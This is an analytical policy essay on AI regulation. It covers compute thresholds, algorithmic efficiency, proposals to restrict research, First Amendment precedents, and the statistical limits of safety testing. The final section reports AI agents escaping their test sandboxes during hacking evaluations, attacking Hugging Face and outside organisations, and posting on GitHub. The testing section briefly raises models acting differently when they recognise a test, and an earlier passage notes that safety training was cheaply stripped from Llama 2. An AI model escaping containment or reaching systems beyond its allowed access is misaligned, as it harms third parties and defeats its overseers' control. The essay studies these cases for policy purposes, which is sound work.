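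*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which better methods force regulators to lower the threshold for the data centres they monitor, and developers can eventually train dangerous models on clusters that nobody monitors. Limits on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. One H100, which is much more powerful than a consumer card, performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. If progress continued at a constant rate, which is not guaranteed, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would need only that many in 9.4 years at *g* = 3, 5.8 years at *g* = 6 and 2.5 years at *g* = 60.

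The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. According to Epoch AI, most of them miss much of the progress in the later stages of training, which would make them too low. But developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the estimates too high. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that one standard method could overstate the growth rate as much as ninefold, because it assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any time.

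MIRI's figure measures how quickly latecomers catch up, which is the right quantity for judging a fixed threshold. However, some latecomers catch up through distillation, which means training on the output of a stronger model. In one early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires a stronger model to exist first, so a rule that slowed frontier development would also slow the developers who copy it. A secret project working alone could not expect to improve at 60× a year.

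### Whether small projects get the gains

A more fundamental objection to the threshold arithmetic is that better methods may help large projects far more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes to the years 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with modern improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each model needed. Most improvements each saved less than half the compute. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

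Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. They multiply this by 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training data, and by 2.6 for everything else. The result is a gain of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

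On this account, better methods would have given someone working with 10¹⁶ operations only about a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than better hardware did. A researcher in a garage benefits least, which supports Scherer's expectation that large companies would keep their advantage.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of the idea in a formula:

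capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the training compute. Better methods help only while *A* is below *T*. Suppose a capability of 1,000 takes 100 units of compute with methods of quality 10. Improving the methods to 20 cuts the compute to 50. Once *A* reaches about 32, the compute needed is also about 32, and further improvements don't reduce it. If capabilities worked this way, *C*/*g*ᵗ would be accurate only until the compute needed reached its minimum, and a threshold set below that minimum would never go out of date for that capability.

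Nobody knows where that minimum is for real models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated the results to more than 10²². Epoch AI calls extrapolation across five orders of magnitude "heroic". It also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

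The objection is also weaker for a medium-sized company than for McGinnis's garage. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for 2023 assumes 1.3 × 10²² operations, and a project just below the European threshold would use almost 800 times as many. Such a project is enormous by their standards and should get most of the gains, yet it would avoid the Act's duties for the most capable models unless the European Commission noticed it.

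Discovering better methods may also take large experiments. If a new method looks unimpressive in a small model, a researcher without much compute may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow both the discovery of new methods and the use of existing ones.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more sceptical about what compute limits would achieve. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. A cap of eight H100s, or of the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed half of them. But the compute used for the more demanding innovations doubled every year.

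The two findings are compatible. Barnett counts innovations, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure gains, and find that two innovations account for 88% of those they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. A limit that allowed half of all innovations might block most of the progress or very little, depending on which half it allowed. The transformer would have passed either of Barnett's tests at the size its inventors trained, but they could not have seen how much it would help at the scale of training used in 2023.

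Researchers would also adapt to a limit on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they may have found methods that work best at large scale because their compute kept growing. If a treaty stopped that growth, they would start looking for methods that suit small models, and their past record would be a poor guide to how many they would find.

### What lower thresholds would cost

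If methods improve sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three to keep covering the same capability. After two years, it would cover training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. After three, it would cover a run of about 133,000 H100-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that run would cost about $270,000, which many start-ups and university departments could afford.

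Regulators would then have far more developers to supervise, most of them harmless. The EU's AI Office may already be short of staff, and checking start-ups' paperwork would leave it less time to supervise OpenAI. Small developers would also have to pay for lawyers and reports, and some would give up or sell to a larger company. In the American states, the $500 million revenue test would exempt them from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

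A lower threshold is worth its drawbacks only if the capability stays dangerous. Defenders can fix software vulnerabilities and screen DNA orders, so what a frontier model can do in 2026 may be less dangerous by 2029. But if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon and no defence exists, regulators have as much reason to care about the hundredth such model as the first. A threshold meant to catch unfamiliar risks should therefore rise with the frontier, while one meant to contain a known danger has to fall as methods improve, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

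European law has more room to adjust. The European Commission's *Article 51*, its online copy of that part of the AI Act, shows that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities whatever its training compute, and it must amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements require it. This solves the legal problem, but the Commission still has to find out about capable models below the threshold. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

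Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to show how a technical definition can fail. The Act regulated home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments invest in expertise and information before adopting detailed rules. That would help the Commission use its power to designate models, though expertise alone doesn't reveal a model that its developer keeps private.

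### Changes to published models

A person who downloads an open-weight model gets its full capability for free, without repeating training that may have taken 10²⁶ operations, and can alter it with very little compute. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200.

Regulators have mostly chosen to leave people who modify existing models alone. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes guidelines that the Commission adopted on July 18, 2025. Under them, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 2, a third would be about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, or nine years of computing on a single H100.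 The American state laws likewise depend on how much training the developer itself has done.

Thousands of people adapt open models to translate minority languages or answer questions about one company's products, and it would be unreasonable to treat them all as frontier developers. A lower limit would also do little to stop a criminal, who can make the changes at home and has no reason to publish them. Other laws may still punish what the criminal does with the model. But a rule on development is most likely to work before the original developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

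How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025, before the models of 2026 were released, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the overall frontier by about three months on average. The September 2026 gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Xiaomi's leading open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index can't be converted directly into months. Artificial Analysis revised the index that month, so older scores don't show when a closed model first reached the Xiaomi model's level.

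If open models still trail closed ones by about three months, that lag is short compared with the time it takes to make law. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. A closed model's safeguards can keep a dangerous capability from the public only until someone publishes an open model with the same capability. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerabilities if they know which ones the closed model can exploit.

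### Research with fewer people

Regulators can also get information from the people who work on a project, and automated research could weaken that source. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But among the tasks of four to eight hours that it completed successfully, more than half still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security (2026).

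IFP, an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automating AI research. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. The evidence is less clear for choosing which experiments to run than for writing code, and Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. A simple model by METR projects that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028.

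These measures can't be converted directly into staff numbers. If a project needed 100 researchers and AI took over 26% of the work without supervision, 74 people could do the rest. Supervising the AI would reduce that saving, and a company racing its competitors will probably use any spare staff to do more research. At 90% automation, the same project might need 10 people.

A project run mostly by AI agents would have few insiders, which would make it easier to keep secret. Suppose each person on an illegal project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 63% with 100 people, 52% with 74 and about 10% with ten. The organisers could also choose ten people more carefully than 100. Volkswagen's fraud and the Soviet biological weapons programme both came to light partly because an insider talked.

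Automated researchers, however, need chips to run on and to carry out experiments, whereas a human theorist can work out a new method on paper. A small group that replaced theorists with thousands of AI agents could hide its staff more easily than before, but might still need a data centre that inspectors could find. Better methods would reduce the computing power needed, but if the largest gains still appear only in large training runs, the group would continue to depend on a large supply of chips.

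## Whether research itself can be restricted

If better methods can produce a dangerous capability with less compute than any threshold set by regulation, one response is to restrict research on those methods. Regulators would then have to decide which research to forbid before anyone knows where it leads. McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that AI research could be done in a garage, thinks they cannot make that decision, and he gives four premises for this view in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022).

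- Regulators cannot tell which lines of research create existential threats, so they would hold up useful work.
- The threats are neither imminent nor probable, which makes the dangerous lines even harder to identify.
- A country that regulates alone may strengthen rogue nations.
- An international ban is impossible, because it is difficult or impossible to check for prohibited research in another country.

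McGinnis would instead have governments subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, and they would also learn about the dangers by doing so. His worries about rogue nations and verification also apply to limits on large training runs. Identification is mostly a problem for restricting research, and one well-known method shows how hard it can be.

### A safety method that sold chatbots

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which addressed a safety problem. People find it hard to write down exactly what they want, and an AI system that pursues a badly written goal may do something nobody intended. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict the answers, then rewarded the system for behaviour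 that this model rated highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model also made up facts less often. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with much the same method, and its competitors hurried to catch up.

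The method made models more obedient and useful enough to sell. Christiano has defended the work as good for safety overall, while critics think it sped up the AI race. A regulator in 2017 would have had to foresee that a paper about backflips and Atari games would lead to ChatGPT. This is good evidence for McGinnis's claim about identification.

It is weaker evidence against regulating later work. By 2022, anyone could see the gain in capability in OpenAI's own results. McGinnis says that dangerous research is harder to identify when the threats are remote, which implies that it gets easier to identify as they approach. His chapter came out four months before ChatGPT, and fewer experts would now call the threats improbable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction,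 if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A survey can't establish the true probability, but this one shows that researchers dispute the premise that the threats are "not probable".

McGinnis's subsidies also require someone to identify safe research. In his 2010 essay, he suggested that panels of computer and cognitive scientists award grants, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does in medicine. They would choose projects designed both to advance AI and to provide safeguards. He doubted that a prize would work, because the government could not define friendly AI clearly enough to pick a winner. A panel using these criteria would probably have funded the 2017 work on human preferences, and so helped to bring about ChatGPT.

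Subsidies have one advantage over a ban, because a grant panel only has to find some good projects, while regulators enforcing a ban have to catch nearly all the dangerous ones. A mistaken ban can also stop a whole field, whereas a mistaken grant usually just wastes money. But a grant that speeds up dangerous work does much more harm than wasting money.

An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about a technology should not rule out regulating it. Policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks, though the article accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. This is a reply to people who want to wait for proof of danger, but it is less help in deciding which papers to stop, because officials have no equivalent of the gases that climate regulators know to measure.

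Even people who agree that AGI is dangerous may disagree about which research to slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of developing AGI early. This could be reckless, because no one would yet know which designs are safe, but it could also be wise, because progress would be slow and gradual while the tools and hardware are primitive.

### How four proposals would decide the case

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three proposals for restricting research, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains a more detailed one. The last column is a guess at how each would have affected training on human preferences.

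| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy and Fox | A review board | Is the research related to AGI, or to safety? | Approve it in 2017 as safety research |
| Posner | A federal board on catastrophic risks | Does the project create an undue risk to human survival? | Approve it in 2017 and in 2022 |
| Wilson | An international body of experts | Is there a "reasonable level of concern" about the field? | No action in 2017; possibly limits on the whole field by 2023 |
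| Scher and colleagues | A division of the treaty organisation | Would it materially advance AI towards superintelligence? | Allow the robot experiments; restrict the work on language models |

Yampolskiy and Fox propose review boards modeled on those that oversee university research on human subjects. The proposed boards could supervise AGI research, limit its funding or ban it, while encouraging work on safety. Training on human preferences fits the description of both AGI research and safety work, so the decision would depend on which description the board found more convincing. Researchers who wanted approval would also learn to describe their work as safety research. University boards would not have reviewed the project on human preferences in any case, because its researchers did not work at universities.

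Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, proposed a law under which a federal board would review projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. But the board would consider one project at a time. If a thousand projects each contributed a thousandth of what a dangerous system needs, none would create an undue risk alone, and the board could reasonably approve them all.

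Wilson's treaty would avoid this problem by relying on experts' judgement of the whole field. Once they agreed there was a reasonable level of concern, countries would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. The treaty would also provide for oversight of scientific publications. But the experts might agree too late. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had earlier reported overall scepticism about AGI risk, so the treaty would probably have done nothing in 2017. If the 2023 survey had triggered it, the method would already have been public for six years.

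Scher and colleagues restrict research by its likely effects. Their list covers

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs,
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or to evade the treaty's compute limits,
- advances in manufacturing AI chips, and
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty organisation would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. No country could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

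OpenAI's 2022 result almost certainly counts as restricted research, since people preferred the trained model to one with over 100 times as many parameters. The article makes no general exception for safety research. Officials could classify the method as controlled and let the work continue under supervision, or prohibit it and lose a useful way to improve models' behavior. This is the most definite of the four answers, but it could hinder safety researchers.

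Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think it necessary because a limit on compute would fail if methods kept improving. They also fear that methods could improve suddenly, perhaps with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, so the treaty organisation could extend the restrictions to new fields. Researchers could ask the organisation for a ruling on their own work, but the uncertainty might still deter some from legal projects.

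The draft treaty partly avoids having to judge ideas in advance because, besides monitoring chips, it would restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have evidence that somebody had done restricted research. They could therefore catch a new idea when somebody tried it at scale, but not while it was on paper or running on a handful of chips.

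### What American courts have decided

A law against publishing AI research in the United States would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher argue that classifying the research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on publication in advance. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

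In 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to block an article in the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it from unclassified sources, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. This doctrine is known as "born secret". According to EBSCO, government witnesses said the article could help others build a bomb, while defence witnesses said scientists already knew what was in it.

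In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing the disputed passages while the case continued. He found that the government had met its burden under the Atomic Energy Act and shown a threat of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reported that he weighed the possible mistakes on each side and thought that one in the magazine's favour could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

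Warren granted only a preliminary injunction. The magazine asked him to lift it, but he kept it in place after hearing arguments in June 1979. Then other newspapers published the information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article that November, as First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records. No appeals court ever ruled on the injunction or on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Other judges may find Warren's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

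Most AI papers would be much harder to suppress on Warren's test. Morland described a weapon that was known to work and could kill people on an enormous scale. A paper on a better training method would cause harm only if someone used it to train a model, the model turned out to be dangerous, and someone then misused it or lost control of it. The government would struggle to call that harm immediate. It might do better against a paper that gave working instructions for a specific attack. An injunction might also fail to keep research secret, as it did in Morland's case, because other people may be able to work out the same things.

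In the other main case, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the version that people write and read. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could see it. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a district court decided that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

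In 1999 two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that source code could be protected as speech. They objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision, and provided no adequate review by a court. They stressed that they were not ruling that all software is speech. Mark and Scher say that the judges denied protection to object code, the version that a machine runs, but the judges left that question open because Snuffle's object code was not at issue. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

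People often cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is protected speech. As Scher pointed out in his 2025 talk, the decision does not bind other courts. Appeals courts have since also treated source code as speech, but have considered what it does as well as what it expresses. In 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but probably not model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument. They also think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models if it had proper procedural safeguards. On this view, the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model much more easily than stop a professor from explaining how to train one.

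Both cases were about publishing, and neither settles whether the government may forbid an experiment. A limit on what people may do with a thousand chips looks more like a rule about handling dangerous materials than like censorship, though a court might disagree. A ban on publishing would also miss much of the most important work, because frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret.

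The government has more freedom to withdraw its own money. Scher gives the example of the 2014 US pause on funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The experiments remained legal, so anyone with private money could continue them. A similar funding pause would leave a serious gap in AI, where companies pay for the most expensive research themselves.

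### Restraint in other sciences

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, for fear that Germany would build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published. In 1940 Szilard withheld a result showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. Mark and Scher recount that German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Secrecy worked there because few people could do the measurement and a war gave them a reason to hide it. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

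Biologists have since tried to restrain three kinds of research, which the table compares with work on AI methods.

| Research | Who could do it | Who wanted to | How a breach came, or would come, to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | A growing number of specialised laboratories | Many, but waiting cost them little | A journalist reported it |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories, with help from a fertility clinic | Very few | A journalist found the records and the scientist announced it |
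| Mirror-image bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Very few | Probably through grants, colleagues or orders for unusual materials |
| New AI training methods | Anyone with a few chips; for large experiments, a few companies | Most of the industry | A large experiment needs a data centre; a small one may leave no trace |

**Asilomar.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked everyone to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. Scher and colleagues note that the resulting guidelines prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

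The pause appears to have held. It lasted about seven months and covered experiments that any biologist could recognise. The people who proposed it were those who most wanted to do the experiments, and they could expect to continue afterwards. The NIH's 1976 rules applied to scientists who received its grants, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

Competition still led to a violation. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and a journalist at *Science* later made the episode public. The Asilomar rules became looser as experience suggested that the work was safer than people had feared. That helped the rules last, but no one can assume that AI will also prove safer than feared.

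He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, altered a gene in human embryos in the hope of protecting the children from HIV, and twin girls were born in 2018. Many laboratories could edit the genes of a human embryo by then. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until people understood the risks better and broadly agreed that it was acceptable. Chinese guidelines also prohibited it, but without a clear criminal penalty.

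The news broke that November, when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui, who had expected fame, then announced the births in online videos. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none made it public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

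The punishment probably discouraged imitators, although few scientists had wanted to do this anyway. That may be changing, since in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. The case also raises a worry about detection, because the world found out only after the children were born, and only because the scientist wanted people to know, whereas a company with a secret training method would not want that.

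**Mirror life.** Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to build mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to control them. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

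"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large investment. The paper did not object to mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, so researchers could keep most of the practical benefits without making a living cell. These are unusually good conditions for restraint, but nobody has tested that restraint yet, and it will become harder to maintain once more laboratories have the necessary skills.

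### What AI research has in common with these cases

Scientists found restraint easiest when they could say exactly what they were giving up. A ban on implanting edited embryos is clear, and a ban on training models with more than 10²⁶ operations is nearly as clear. But under a ban on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, researchers would have to guess whether their own work was covered.

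AI differs most from the other cases in how many people want to continue the research. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of work, and hardly anyone needed a mirror bacterium. AI companies would have to give up the work on which their valuations depend, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. McGinnis was right that many scientists would refuse an oath against such research. But in 2026 a thousand or more employees called for work on tools to slow AI development, which suggests that some would welcome a limit if it also bound their competitors.

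The biologists also depended on institutions that could refuse to help them, such as grant agencies and fertility clinics. AI researchers depend on companies with data centres to test a method at large scale. A regulator could therefore require approval for large experiments, and a company that ignored the requirement would risk leaving evidence in its records and its chip use. But a theorist or a student with one graphics card needs nobody's permission. The comparison supports limits on large experiments, but gives little reason to think that governments could stop people from having and sharing ideas.

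Scher and colleagues would restrict research by focusing on the researchers. They think that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI research, although about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. Governments would track where leading researchers worked, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and provide a secure way to report a restricted discovery made by accident. They could also pay researchers to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did this for former Soviet weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad. Paying AI researchers would cost far more. Scher also called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

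Restrictions on research would be even weaker if AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then have to find out whether anyone was using existing models to improve AI, which Scher expects to be much harder than keeping track of people.

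## The risk that remains when rules are kept

Some risk would remain even if every developer obeyed every AI rule and no research fell outside the rules. Lawmakers can require precautions only against dangers that somebody has thought of, and developers can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will encounter. A run of good results can also make people careless. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives this record as one reason why engineers neglected safety warnings.

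### What a clean test record shows

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ ≈ 3/*n*

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the results for 20 and 50 trials, and the same formula gives the others.

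| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Nine flights without a failure therefore could not rule out a failure rate above one in four, although NASA had plenty of other evidence about the shuttle. AdvBench, a public safety test, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that refused all of them might still answer one harmful request in 175. At that rate, 100,000 harmful requests a day (an invented number) would lead to about 570 harmful answers.

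In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result, meaning a test that produces no harmful answer, should change a regulator's mind. Suppose the regulator thinks it equally likely that a model answers harmfully to one request in 1,000 or to one in 2,000. After 520 clean results, the probability of the higher rate drops only from 50% to about 44%. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean results can't halve the odds in its favour. A model that helps one user in a million to make a biological weapon could therefore pass any test of this kind that a developer could afford.

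Kaur does not conclude that safety tests are worthless. Fewer than 500 clean results cut the odds that a harm occurs in 1% of cases, rather than 0.5%, to a tenth of what they were. Skilled attackers also provide better evidence than a fixed list of requests. If a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Those percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that requiring skilled attacks would achieve more than requiring longer lists.

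Developers sometimes publish too little for anyone to do these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% can't be interpreted without the number of trials, because 0 failures in 20 trials and 0 in 20,000 both give 0%. Lawmakers could fix this easily by requiring developers to publish how many trials they ran and how they chose them.

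Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet are a harder problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to decide when to stop looking for them. Testers keep an upper estimate of the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure, and stop when it falls below a chosen threshold. Without further assumptions, they can't say in advance how many trials this will take, because the system might have a huge number of different failures, each very rare.

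All these methods depend on the tests resembling real use. They fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if customers find uses that the testers did not anticipate.

### Whether anyone can prove an AI system safe

Some writers argue that the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of tests. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a thought experiment.

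No checker can be right about the safety of every AI program. If one existed, a hostile programmer could put a copy of it inside a new AI program that runs the checker on itself. If the result is "safe", the program does something harmful. If the result is "unsafe", it does nothing harmful. The checker is therefore wrong about this program whichever result it gives.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can build a verifier that certifies an AGI as safe for every input. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some systems may be safe even though nobody can prove it within a given mathematical framework.

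Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that it is about *arbitrary* programs. A regulator only has to judge the systems that developers submit, and can refuse any that come without a proof. Engineers could build systems from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. Some programming languages already work roughly like this. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) notes in passing that they restrict how people may write programs in return for guarantees about what the programs will do. As a result, these languages also reject some harmless programs.

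The theorem doesn't cover a neural network that takes inputs of a fixed size, because it always finishes and somebody could in principle check every input. Checking them all is hopeless in practice, since a request of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ possible requests. Melo and colleagues instead suggest a filter, a second program that would examine each output and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless answer. AI agents work in repeated steps and might never produce a final output to examine, so they would also need a fixed limit on the number of steps.

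Melo and colleagues admit that the main obstacle is defining "unacceptable" precisely enough for a program to apply. For example, the same answer about a toxin may help a doctor or a poisoner.

Undecidability adds little to the case against regulation, because the theorem applies equally to aircraft software, which regulators certify anyway. The practical obstacle is that no developer can currently prove a frontier model safe, so a rule requiring proof would amount to a ban.

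### The agents that escaped from their tests

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the usual safety filters to get an accurate measurement. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents from the internet. A day before it admitted its part in the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had got out of its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

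Anthropic had similar failures. It said in July that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, some of which dated back to April. No other frontier developer had disclosed anything comparable by then, but KQED notes that others may have had such incidents without disclosing them.

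Developers test their models' hacking ability partly because their own safety frameworks require it. In these cases the tests themselves put outsiders at risk, and a rule that only required more tests would have created more opportunities for an escape.

Several rules may have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect.

| Rule | Did it apply? | Could full compliance have prevented the attack? |
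|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but OpenAI may not have had to report the attack | Only if OpenAI's own framework had required stronger containment |
| EU AI Act | Partly, since OpenAI released one of the models during the incident; the Commission could not enforce these duties until August | Possibly, if the duty to manage risks had led OpenAI to isolate its tests better |
| UK and EU data-protection law | Yes, if the attack exposed personal data | Not through the duty to report, which begins after a breach |
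| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Doubtful, because it requires intent | No, because nobody at OpenAI decided to attack |

HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a breach of personal data has to be reported even if the attacker was not human. The American hacking law is harder to apply because, as Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out, no human at OpenAI intended the attack. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) says it is too early to tell whether anyone broke the law.

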